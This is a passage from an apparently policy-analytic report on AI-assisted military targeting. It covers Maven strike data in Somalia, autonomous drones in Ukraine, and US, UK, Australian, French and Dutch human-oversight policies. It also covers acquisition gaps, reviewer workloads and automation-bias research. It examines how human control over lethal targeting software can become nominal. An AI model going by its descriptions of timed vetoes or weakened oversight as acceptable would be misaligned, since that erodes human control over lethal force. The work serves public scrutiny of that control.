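The rules for US strikes in Somalia also changed in 2017. In March, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump designated parts of the country an area of "active hostilities". Until then, according to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*, American forces could usually target suspected members of the armed group al-Shabaab only if they threatened the United States. The new directive let US Africa Command kill anyone it deemed a member and required less coordination between agencies before a strike. Shabibi also mentions looser rules on civilian harm, approvals lower down the chain of command and greater use of private contractors.

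The rules on civilians may not have changed much in practice. Informed Comment (2018) reports that General Thomas Waldhauser, then head of Africa Command, told journalists in April 2017 that he would keep the Obama-era requirement of near-certainty that no civilians would be harmed. If he did, looser rules are a weaker alternative explanation for the higher toll per strike. The wider choice of targets would still explain much of the rise in strikes. Since the directive took effect before Maven arrived, counting March to December 2017 separately would help distinguish its effects from Maven's.

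The casualty records also have problems. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* explains that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the pre-2019 information, and that it has become harder to attribute a strike to one force. The Intercept (2020) reported that Airwars had found 61 events since 2007 in which US action allegedly harmed civilians. For 31 of them, either Africa Command had confirmed the harm or Airwars had at least two credible sources.

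Shabibi's two minimums add up to 104 deaths in four years, which is above the low end of Airwars' range of 91 to 167 for the whole campaign since 2007, a period of nearly nineteen years. The two counts probably include different reports, so his figures may rest partly on weaker reports than the word "minimum" suggests.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that the number of the 153 strikes that used Maven is classified. It could be low, since special operators in Somalia disliked the early software enough to disconnect it. According to Bot Mutiny, Manson's book gives early detection rates below 30 per cent, and sometimes below 10 per cent, but these were for unfamiliar terrain and may not apply to Somalia, where the developers got their first training footage.

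The analysis therefore can't show that Maven caused more civilian deaths. Shabibi concludes only that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm, and the data support that. But the data would look much the same if Maven had reduced harm a little while the new rules increased it a lot.

Evidence that AI has protected civilians would have to come from the military, which knows what its staff saw before each strike but may not have kept the right records. In Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a US military spokesperson says the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific airstrikes. If that's true, neither the military nor its critics can show whether AI saved anyone. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, argues in *Is AI already killing people by accident?* that until militaries study collateral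 damage empirically, nobody will really know whether AI is helping or hurting. A useful study would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same country, under the same rules, which would require a log of when staff used it.

There is a public account of what the software contributed to one strike. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. They focused most of their surveillance on the compound. About 300 metres away, two men were driving a friend, Barakat, home after a day's work at an olive press. Maven's software detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed the two men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

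Manson's book disclosed Maven's part in this only in 2026. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and, according to Shabibi, never released the results of a second review that followed an investigation by the broadcaster NPR.

Going by the public account, the model correctly detected a vehicle. The label didn't show who was inside or where they were going, and a person decided to attack. A more accurate vehicle detector wouldn't have saved the two men, though a less accurate one might have, by missing the vehicle. Better detection protects civilians only if someone then finds out whether the people detected are civilians.

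### Adversaries and the front line in Ukraine

The UK government's *Strategic Defence Review 2025* (2025) argues that whoever gets new technology to their forces quickest "will have the advantage". It cites Russian aggression, closer cooperation between Britain's adversaries and the use of drones in Ukraine, where they now kill more people than traditional artillery does. The strongest form of the argument is that a country that holds back alone doesn't prevent AI warfare and loses more of its own soldiers to it.

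The best example of AI targeting as an answer to jamming comes from Ukraine. A pilot usually steers a small attack drone by radio while watching its video. Russian jammers drown out the radio signal, often in the final stretch, when the drone flies low and close to the jammer. Developers have therefore put image-tracking software on the drone. The pilot marks a vehicle while the link still works, and if the link then fails, the software keeps the vehicle centred in the camera image and steers the drone towards it. Some Ukrainian and Russian units instead avoid jamming by controlling the drone through a long fibre-optic cable.

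With this kind of software, a person still chooses the target, but that is no longer true if developers let the drone search for one by itself. According to War on the Rocks (2026), a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented case in Ukraine of civilian deaths from a weapon with no human involvement. The incident supports the claim that adversaries won't hold back from using such weapons, but it is also a reason to be careful about following them.

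Britain has sought data from Ukraine as well as lessons. On 24 August 2026, on his first foreign trip as prime minister, Andy Burnham signed an agreement that made Britain the first international partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs. British developers can use Ukrainian battlefield data to train military models, and Ukraine gets British research and development in return. Combat footage is valuable because exercises can't reproduce an enemy's camouflage or jamming, but it will help Britain most in a war similar to Ukraine's.

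This does little to support a headquarters' case for faster target lists. The drone needs autonomy because jamming cuts off the person who controls it, and it may have only seconds to finish its attack. Officers at a headquarters can normally still reach their analysts, lawyers and databases. They are short of time and staff, but they can add people, drop less important targets or wait.

The targets differ too. A drone pilot near the front mostly marks vehicles and soldiers in an area that many civilians have left, while a headquarters list can include a warehouse in a town or somebody's home. If the pilot has marked a tank, losing the link to the drone doesn't change what the target is, but each building on a long list needs its own evidence.

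The argument does apply to mobile launchers and air-defence radars. These may disappear before a slow headquarters staff can act on them, so the staff has a reason to hurry much like the drone pilot's. A government that wants to rely on Ukraine's experience should therefore state which targets it means.

War on the Rocks also notes that safeguards can put a military at a disadvantage if its adversary has none. The size of the disadvantage depends on the safeguard. Taking a second look at a moving launcher might give it time to escape, but showing the date of the satellite image next to a proposed target adds almost no delay.

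### Working with allies

On 22 September 2026 Burnham announced an AI and autonomy partnership with the United States, partly to help the two militaries work together. The practical case is good, because British and American units that fight side by side need to exchange sensor data. A British defence official told Janes in June 2025 that the Digital Targeting Web should connect any sensor to a full range of weapons, and that it drew on lessons from Ukraine, Gaza and other conflicts.

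Sharing data doesn't require much AI, though. Two forces could agree on common formats and secure links and still have people nominate every target. Sharing software also doesn't make them agree on whom they may strike, so staff would still have to reconcile their no-strike lists and rules of engagement.

It also creates dependence. Some British politicians and officials fear an American "kill switch" that would let Washington cut off systems British forces rely on in combat. War on the Rocks adds that Britain depends on the goodwill of American AI companies to test their models. A force that can't test a model has trouble judging how much to trust its detections.

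European governments have responded by looking for suppliers of their own. That could reduce their dependence on Washington, but RUSI doubts that it would necessarily help civilians. It is unclear whether European systems could distinguish military targets from civilians better than American ones, or whether European commanders would use them differently.

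## What human oversight have governments promised?

The governments that buy this software all promise, in some form, that people will stay responsible for the use of force. Most of the promises leave their key word undefined, so what each one covers matters at least as much as how it is worded. Most apply to autonomous weapons, and software that only recommends a target may not count as an autonomous weapon.

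### The American rule on autonomous weapons

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then the deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on US policy. The latest published version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires engineers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". (A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a homing missile, engages only targets that an operator has selected.)

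This standard applies to a weapon's design. A weapon can meet it if it allows the operator to exercise judgment, even if a tired operator fails to do so. The directive separately requires the people who authorise or operate these weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons. Most of them need two reviews by senior officials, one before formal development and one before fielding, but the deputy secretary can waive either review for urgent military need, as SOFREP notes. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need these reviews, and neither do supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles.

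Outsiders have little way to judge how strict the reviews are. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department couldn't comment on the process for any particular weapon. Congress may learn a little more. A provision listed in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, would require the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees about each waiver within 30 days of issuing it.

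American officials chose the word "appropriate" on purpose. In a 2018 paper for talks at the United Nations, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, the US government called it a flexible term because the right level of human judgment differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The government also argued that a person can exercise judgment without manual control, by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon that then guides itself.

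Different situations need different rules, so this argument is sensible up to a point, but it doesn't justify leaving each rule vague. A ship's crew under missile attack may have a few seconds to respond, and requiring an officer to approve each interception could sink the ship. Planners considering a strike on a warehouse may have three weeks. The Pentagon could deal with that difference by writing one rule for missile defence and a stricter one for buildings. It already does something similar when it exempts defensive systems from senior review.

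### Software that only recommends

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions "in weapon systems, including armed platforms". A rocket launcher is clearly a weapon system, but an on-screen map that recommends using the launcher to an officer is harder to classify.

The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes software that points out possible targets to an operator or ranks targets already selected. The directive therefore applies to a detection model installed on an armed drone. It probably doesn't apply if the same model runs on a server at headquarters and the drone receives only coordinates, although a mistaken label would send the drone to the same wrong building. NOTUS also reports that the directive doesn't cover the use of AI or specific protocols for testing it.

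CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close this gap by treating the AI-enabled kill chain, including the software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets, as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours a more modest update, while noting that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed definition.

The CSIS proposal has the better diagnosis, since targets are increasingly chosen in software far from any munition. But it could overwhelm the reviewers, because Maven's map, search tool and damage assessments all contribute to strikes in some way, and suppliers may update the underlying models overnight. A narrower rule might cover only software that nominates or ranks targets, or pairs them with weapons, and require a new review when the software's error rates change by more than a stated amount. Congress could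 also write the rule itself. A Senate panel has approved some provisions on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

### What the new targeting doctrine foresees

Doctrine applies more directly to software that recommends targets, because it describes how staff choose targets, whatever tools they use. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the document and reported on it in June, in an article that NDTV also carried.

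A new chapter on the future of targeting describes today's practice as "human in the loop" and expects it to evolve towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would be a move to a human on the loop. The chapter also warns that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

The same document says the military "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human ...". It says relying on AI alone poses serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but the doctrine doesn't supply them. An appendix on the history of automation in targeting adds that automation doesn't replace human thinking and that commanders stay responsible for following the law of war whatever tool they use. The document also includes new material on reducing harm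 to civilians.

According to the doctrine, one benefit of AI is that it may quickly compare data from several platforms to corroborate what each has collected. That helps only if the records describe the same thing, and it would fail if they were wrongly linked, as the baker's phone and the warehouse were. Several targeting experts suggested a more useful check to Bloomberg, in which software compares a proposed target with public sources such as Google Maps and flags anomalies for a person to examine.

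A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". This statement and the doctrine can both be true, because the official was describing the present and the new chapter describes the future. The statement also depends on what "select" means. People may well make every decision to attack a target, but software already does much of the choosing of which buildings an officer sees, and that could also count as selecting.

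The Joint Staff called the revisions significant and said they came from a multi-year process of exercises, wargames and forecasts. The previous update dates from September 2024, so the expectation that AI will initiate actions isn't necessarily a result of the war with Iran.

American joint doctrine is authoritative, but commanders may depart from it when they judge that exceptional circumstances require it. The instruction to "exercise caution" would be difficult to enforce in any case, because it sets no minimum time, evidence or training. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon hasn't released it, and the only public edition is from 2018. Lawmakers and voters in allied countries who want to know what safeguards accompany the sentence on "human monitoring" have to rely on the passages that Bloomberg quoted.

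### The June memorandum and the missing revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The update is meant to make the Pentagon adopt AI deliberately and choose systems that "respect the chain of command". Agencies also had 90 days to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems, and 120 days to submit standard methods for testing that AI. Part of the policy was to follow in a classified annex.

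The memorandum requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Software that orders a strike unless a supervisor intervenes could meet that definition. The memorandum never mentions human judgment over the use of force, and its only reference to "human oversight" is a criticism that America's competitors show little regard for it.

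Its section on accountability is mostly about protecting Americans from censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance. Harm to foreign civilians comes up only in the statement of purpose, as something AI can help reduce.

The memorandum also rescinded President Biden's memorandum on the same subject and the guidance associated with it. That guidance appears to include a 2024 framework that allowed agencies to use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only with rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. If so, the administration withdrew one of the few American rules that explicitly covered decision support in targeting.

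Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. The privacy group EPIC is more critical, and its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the memorandum could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. Whether it does depends on the updated directive, because the memorandum doesn't itself delete or replace the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

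The 90-day deadline for the revised directive passed on 3 September 2026, and as far as public reporting shows, the Pentagon had not issued it by early December. The directive may be late, or the Pentagon may have finished it without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Withholding the text would break with the practice of 2023, when the department cleared that year's update for public release and announced it in a press release, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*.

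Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, meant to get such systems into service. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports obtaining an internal memo of 30 November that schedules the choice of the command's leader for 7 January 2027 and its first operations for 1 October 2027. If Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation, the memo's signatories expect Hegseth to delegate the authorities he already has. Vincent mentions no comparable date for the rules on what the command's weapons may do by themselves.

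### Britain, Australia and France

Britain has promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The Ministry of Defence made this commitment in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a policy paper published in June 2022. Involvement can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand, such as where it may fly and what it may attack. The ministry does not fix a level of involvement, for a reason close to the American one. It says the right level depends on the weapon, its surroundings and its use.

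The paper's broader principles, such as human responsibility and understanding, cover all of the ministry's AI. A 2024 rulebook, JSP 936, also covers all of it and makes named senior officers responsible for AI risks in their part of the ministry. British policy therefore applies to a system like Asgard more clearly than Directive 3000.09 applies to Maven. But the paper's well-known phrase about human involvement was written for weapons, and the ministry checks its own compliance.

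The ministry reportedly began reviewing its policy in February 2026, and the defence minister Al Carns spoke of removing the human in exceptional cases. If he meant removing the person who watches in real time, the 2022 wording may already allow it, since setting a weapon's limits in advance can count as involvement. If he meant removing people from the decision altogether, the government would have to abandon that wording or interpret it very loosely.

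Andy Burnham's government inherited the policy and the question when it took office later that year. It is unclear whether the government will keep the 2022 standard. Its agreements with Ukraine and the United States are mainly about developing and fielding more military AI, which leaves open how much a person must do before a strike.

Australia's Department of Defence issued an AI policy in March 2026, but the country had already set out its approach to human control in a 2019 paper for the UN talks. The paper describes a "system of control" that starts with legal review and testing and continues through training, rules of engagement and assessment after the weapon's use, so that control does not depend on a single approval. This fits how targeting works better than wording that covers only the final decision to strike. It also makes failures harder to trace, because each office can assume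 that another one did the checking.

France's promise sounds firmer. Florence Parly, then the armed forces minister, said in a 2019 speech that France would not leave life-and-death decisions to a fully autonomous machine. In 2021, the ministry's ethics committee rejected lethal weapons that could act without any human supervision and change their own rules of operation, but accepted weapons with some autonomous functions under certain conditions. Few militaries would want a weapon that can change its own rules, so France has given up less than Parly's speech suggests.

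### Meaningful human control

Many campaigners want a stricter standard than any of these, which they call "meaningful human control". The British group Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013. In 2015 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre broke it down into three conditions. People must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to judge whether the attack is lawful. The weapon must be tested, and its operators trained, so that they can control it effectively. Horowitz later ran the Pentagon office that oversaw the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, which kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

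"Meaningful" is no more precise than "appropriate" until someone specifies what it requires. A reviewer can then check whether those requirements were met. For example, an approval log could show whether the officer opened the target folder, and a training record could show whether anyone had explained the software's error rates.

The Netherlands is the clearest example of a NATO member that has adopted the phrase "meaningful human control". In 2016 its government accepted advice that autonomous weapons must remain under such control, but it placed that control in a "wider loop", in which people choose the kind of target, the weapon and the area, and consider the likely harm to civilians, before they release the weapon. The weapon may then act without further approval. The Dutch position therefore allows some autonomous weapons, but it calls for human judgment at earlier steps, which a promise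 about final approval can leave out.

Some military researchers think the whole standard is a mistake. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that "control" assumes fairly simple machines and a person who micromanages them. They want people to command capable machines much as officers command soldiers, borrowing from mission command, in which a commander sets the purpose, acceptable risk and desired result and trusts subordinates to work out the details.

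The proposal fits Australian Defence Force doctrine, which treats command as including responsibility, authority and accountability, and control more narrowly as carrying out orders. An officer in charge of 40 drones can't steer each one, so a standard that required this would either be ignored or rule out using the drones.

Mission command depends on mutual trust between people. Unlike a drone, a lieutenant who attacks the wrong building can explain why, lose her rank or go to prison, and she knows this beforehand. Hepworth and colleagues ask whether machines can meet the principles of mission command, and for several principles they answer "Yes and No". If a machine can't meet the conditions that justify trusting a subordinate, the commander has to check more, which restores much of what "control" was supposed to mean.

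International negotiators have also moved away from the phrase. The UN expert group on autonomous weapons now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control", wording that combines Britain's "context-appropriate", the American "judgement" and the campaigners' "control". The group's text no longer requires a person to verify targets selected by AI, following American and Russian objections, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which relays a Washington Post report.

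### What each phrase would forbid

The table compares the promises. "Who checks" means whoever is responsible for finding out whether the military kept its promises.

| Document | Date | Key phrase | Covers decision-support systems? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | January 2023 | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Probably not, if the software is separate from a weapon | Senior Pentagon officials, for most autonomous weapons |
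| US joint targeting doctrine | April 2026 | "AI initiates actions with human monitoring" (a forecast) | Yes | Commanders; the text is unpublished |
| US presidential memorandum | June 2026 | "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" | Yes, with all national security AI | Heads of agencies |
| UK *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* | June 2022 | "context-appropriate human involvement" | The phrase covers weapons; the broader principles cover all defence AI | The Ministry of Defence |
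| Australian paper for the UN talks | 2019 | "system of control" | Mainly about autonomous weapons | The Department of Defence, partly through legal reviews |
| French ministerial speech and ethics opinion | 2019 and 2021 | No "fully autonomous" lethal weapons | No | The ministry, with advice from its ethics committee |
| Dutch government position | 2016 | "meaningful human control" | Written for autonomous weapons, but includes earlier targeting decisions | The government, with advice from outside experts |

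Suppose a force could strike the warehouse in three ways. With a quick approval, software proposes the strike and an officer accepts it after 20 seconds without opening the target folder. With a timed veto, the software sends the order after one minute unless the officer stops it. With a searching drone, the officer chooses a district and a one-hour period, and the drone attacks any building it classifies as a drone store.

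None of the phrases clearly forbids the quick approval. Directive 3000.09 probably doesn't cover the software. The approval seems to meet the British and French standards, since a person was involved and the weapon wasn't fully autonomous. The Dutch standard offers the strongest grounds for criticism, because it's hard to call a decision meaningful if the officer knew almost nothing about the target, but the Dutch government wrote it for autonomous weapons. The new American doctrine warns against this kind of over-reliance but doesn't prohibit it.

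With a timed veto, the software and launcher together would probably count as an autonomous weapon system under Directive 3000.09, because the strike happens without further action by an operator. The system would then need the two senior reviews, which it might pass. Britain could accept a timed veto as real-time supervision. The veto is also close to the future practice expected in American doctrine.

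The searching drone would need the American reviews as well. Britain would have to decide whether choosing the district and the hour was enough human involvement in a town full of civilians. France could classify the drone as partly autonomous, because a person set its mission and the drone can't change it. The Netherlands would ask how much the officer knew about the district and the drone's mistakes.

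The strictest promise, which is not in the table, is the Pentagon's statement to reporters that a human is always in the loop, at least for "critical operational decisions". Read literally, it would rule out both the timed veto and the searching drone. But it is an unnamed official's description of current practice, and a later official can drop it without amending any rule.

### From principles to paperwork

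A promise can also fail because nobody turns it into a task. Programme managers who buy software for the Pentagon work from required documents and scheduled reviews, so they can easily overlook a principle that appears in neither.

In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) looked for such gaps in the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main process for buying software quickly and in small releases. They invented a programme called Targeting AI, which combines images, radar and intercepted signals and recommends targets to a person, who makes the final decision. They then worked through the pathway's planning phase for it on paper, using the instructions and guidance in place in November 2025. At each step they checked whether these documents specified what the team should record, who was responsible and what would trigger a decision.

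For comparison, they did the same with an ordinary program that plans fuel-efficient flights. If both programs ran into a gap, the cause was probably the pathway in general. If only Targeting AI did, the cause was more likely specific to AI.

They rated the guidance "explicit" if it gave a direct instruction, "partial" if it was relevant but too general to apply consistently, and "absent" if it was missing.

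| Concern | Rating for Targeting AI | What the guidance leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data and data rights | Partial | Where training data came from and how good its labels must be |
| Testing | Explicit | Little, provided the team finds and uses supplementary AI guidance |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | A record linking each release to its data, model and software |
| Updates and monitoring | Partial | What loss of performance should trigger retraining |
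| Human oversight | Partial | Which review checks it, and by what criteria |

An acquisition team can find principles relevant to human oversight, covering accountability, intended uses and the ability to govern a system. But the acquisition pathway has no standard section on oversight in a required document, no review gate for it and no decision criteria. A team could write "a human will remain in the loop" in its acquisition strategy without anyone having to ask how much time the human gets to decide, what the screen shows or how often testers got the human to accept a wrong target.

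The gap in traceability also matters for oversight because, after a strike on the wrong building, the team might not be able to tell whether a software exploit, poisoned training data, a compromised model or a supplier's component caused the error. The flight planner has fewer of these problems because its data already have owners and its results are predictable.

The study is limited because the targeting AI it examines is hypothetical, the analysis stops before development begins, and one person with experience in defence purchasing assigned all the ratings. It shows that the rules don't require a check on human oversight, though a conscientious manager may still add one. Lugo and Davis recommend an AI-specific branch of the pathway and additions to the existing documents, which seems like less work than writing another set of principles.

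The Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets automatically, and published its report on 14 October 2026. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an NPR story, reports that most teams had taken at least first steps to follow six responsible-AI tenets that the Pentagon set out in a 2021 memo. Four of the 10 officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with those tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after delivery.

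Ten projects are too few to give a rate for the whole department, and some were at an early stage. But the officials were describing their own work, so they had a reason to make it sound better than it was. The teams that ignored the tenets also broke no rule. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and aren't a department instruction.

The officials said they needed more access to people who know the guidance. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which helps provide that guidance, got permission in 2023 to hire 10 people. By February 2026 it had filled three posts, and the auditors thought it was unlikely to fill the rest. A month earlier, Hegseth had said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". The Pentagon agreed with the auditors' recommendations to address the understaffing and spell out the duties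 of the office that oversees AI, but it hadn't carried them out by 22 October.

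## What does the person approving a target actually do?

Official statements about human judgment all depend on a person at a screen who looks at a proposed target and accepts or rejects it. In the Maven Smart System, operators do this in a tool called Target Workbench. They click through it to approve or disapprove targets, rank them and send orders to weapons, according to Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 targets a day*, a news summary of an extract from Manson's book.

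More than one person may review the same target. Fecteau, the US lieutenant colonel, describes analysts who verify the intelligence, lawyers who review the strike and a commander who makes the final decision.

### What the reviewer can check

The Maven map marks potential targets with yellow boxes and uses blue outlines for friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike locations, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*.

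A reviewer can check part of the warehouse's record within a minute by seeing whether the picture shows a warehouse and comparing the coordinates with another map. Finding out whether lorries still arrive at night takes longer, because someone has to look for recent video or send a drone. The reviewer has to take the rest on trust, including how often the model is wrong in this terrain, whether the intercepted phone belongs to the warehouse, and what a language model left out of its summary. The blue outlines show only the schools that somebody entered in a database, so a building without one may still be a school.

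CSIS writes that Maven makes validating AI labels "quick and straightforward" and can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour or judgment. Its evidence covers speed and staff numbers, but not how many mistakes reviewers catch.

GZERO Media relays Manson's account of an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but later changed his mind. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets came up, with little idea why the software had flagged them.

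This is one anecdote, and fast clicking isn't necessarily careless. If the boxes surround tanks in an open field, a second or two each may be enough. It's unclear whether he was confirming labels or approving strikes. It is more worrying that he couldn't see the reasons. A tank is visible in the image, but the evidence that a warehouse holds drones comes from other days and sensors. A reviewer who can't see that evidence has no basis for disagreeing.

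Refusing a target is also harder than accepting it. Accepting takes a click, whereas refusing can mean asking for another image, waiting for a free drone and explaining the delay to a commander. If the target is a rocket launcher, it may move and fire at somebody in the meantime, and others will know who delayed the strike. A wrong approval may not be discovered for months, if at all.

There is little public evidence on how strongly this affects reviewers. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, says governments should examine incentives that reward speed and efficiency, but gives no cases of officers who suffered for refusing to approve a target. However, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite psychology research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than harmful action, which would make refusal the safer choice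 for the reviewer. A lot probably depends on the commander. Brigadier General John Cogbill, Central Command's deputy director of operations, told Manson that "shortening kill chains is universally good", and a reviewer who works for him presumably knows his view.

### Minutes per target

The push for faster targeting is older than AI. In 2000 John Jumper, then head of the US Air Combat Command, wanted his forces to destroy emerging targets within "single-digit minutes", according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. But the number of targets has grown since. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that targeting may now move faster than people can authenticate it, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

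The usually quoted figures come from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which has produced computer-vision models for Maven. By its account, computer vision raised the number of targets US forces could handle in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and language models then raised it to 5,000. CSIS attributes the claim of a fivefold increase to a single anonymous official. The 5,000 figure is also a claim about how many targets US forces could handle, not how many they hit. They hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran and, after three weeks, settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to a CSIS estimate in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). Manson cautions in Hendrix's interview that the volume "doesn't have to be because of AI".

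The number of reviewers isn't public, so we assume 50, each working one 12-hour shift a day. Together they have 50 × 12 × 60 = 36,000 minutes a day. The last column of the table shows the case in which an analyst, a lawyer and an officer must each look at every target separately.

| Targets a day | Minutes per target, one reviewer each | Minutes per reviewer, three reviewers each |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 120 | 40 |
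| 500 | 72 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 36 | 12 |
| 5,000 | 7.2 | 2.4 |

In 36 minutes, a reviewer can read most of the target folder and look at a second image. Seven minutes is enough for the summary and one or two checks, and is still far longer than the 20 seconds that Israeli officers reportedly spent on some names in Gaza. But the 36- and seven-minute figures are averages that assume reviewers never take a break, and targets tend to arrive in bursts.

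Palantir's own numbers suggest a similar pace. In an interview clip broadcast by Democracy Now!, Shyam Sankar, the company's chief technology officer, praised the software it sells by comparing two wars. He said that planning for about 1,000 targets in the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, and that in the war with Iran one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. If that person worked 12 hours a day for all 14 days, each target got about five minutes. Each target in 2003 took between one and three weeks of one person's work.

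### Targets that staff vetted earlier

Defenders of the system can reply that dividing minutes by targets is misleading, because staff vetted many targets long before the day of the strike. This is a good reply for a war with a prepared target list, but Manson tells Bateman that many targets in Iran would have been moving and may not have been chosen beforehand.

Suppose that 4,000 of the 5,000 targets already have a finished folder and that a reviewer needs two minutes to confirm each one. That takes 8,000 minutes and leaves 28,000 for the 1,000 new targets, or 28 minutes each instead of 7.2. Analysts had also spent hours or days on the older targets before the period counted here.

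In two minutes, the reviewer can confirm that the folder is complete and that the warehouse is still standing in the latest picture, but probably not that the drones are still inside. If a proper check with fresh intelligence took ten minutes, the 4,000 old targets alone would take 40,000 minutes, more than the whole staff has. So at this rate the defence works only if the check on the day is short, and a short check is more likely to miss a change. If one folder in 200 had gone out of date, 20 of the 4,000 targets would be wrong, and each would look as well documented as the rest. Outdated intelligence of this kind is the most likely explanation for the strike on the school in Minab.

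A force could deal with much of this by sorting targets by how quickly they change. A warehouse that staff vetted in March may have a new tenant by June, while a runway will still be a runway. Spending ten minutes on each of the 800 most changeable targets and two on each of the other 3,200 would take 14,400 minutes, which would still leave almost 22 minutes for each new target.

### Automation bias

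More time doesn't help reviewers who have stopped looking for mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. It can cause errors of commission, in which someone acts on a wrong output, for example by approving a strike on a bakery that the software labeled a "drone store". It can also cause errors of omission, in which someone misses something because the software didn't flag it.

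The opposite problem is algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because a machine gave it. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both tendencies in a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each participant classified ten aircraft. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and some of the features were hidden. In most rounds, a supposed team member then gave an opinion, and the participant could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether this adviser was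 an AI or a human analyst, whether it was well tested or still in testing, and whether it was right.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course might therefore make a reviewer more trusting of AI, at least at first. However, few of the 9,000 participants knew much about AI, and only 25 answered both quiz questions about it correctly.

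In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds, where looking carefully at the aircraft was enough to get the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent.

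These percentages understate the problem, because they seem to be shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, and the advice was wrong in only about half of those. For trials with wrong advice, the study's statistical model gives 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, which are better figures for judging how often a reviewer would let a bad target through.

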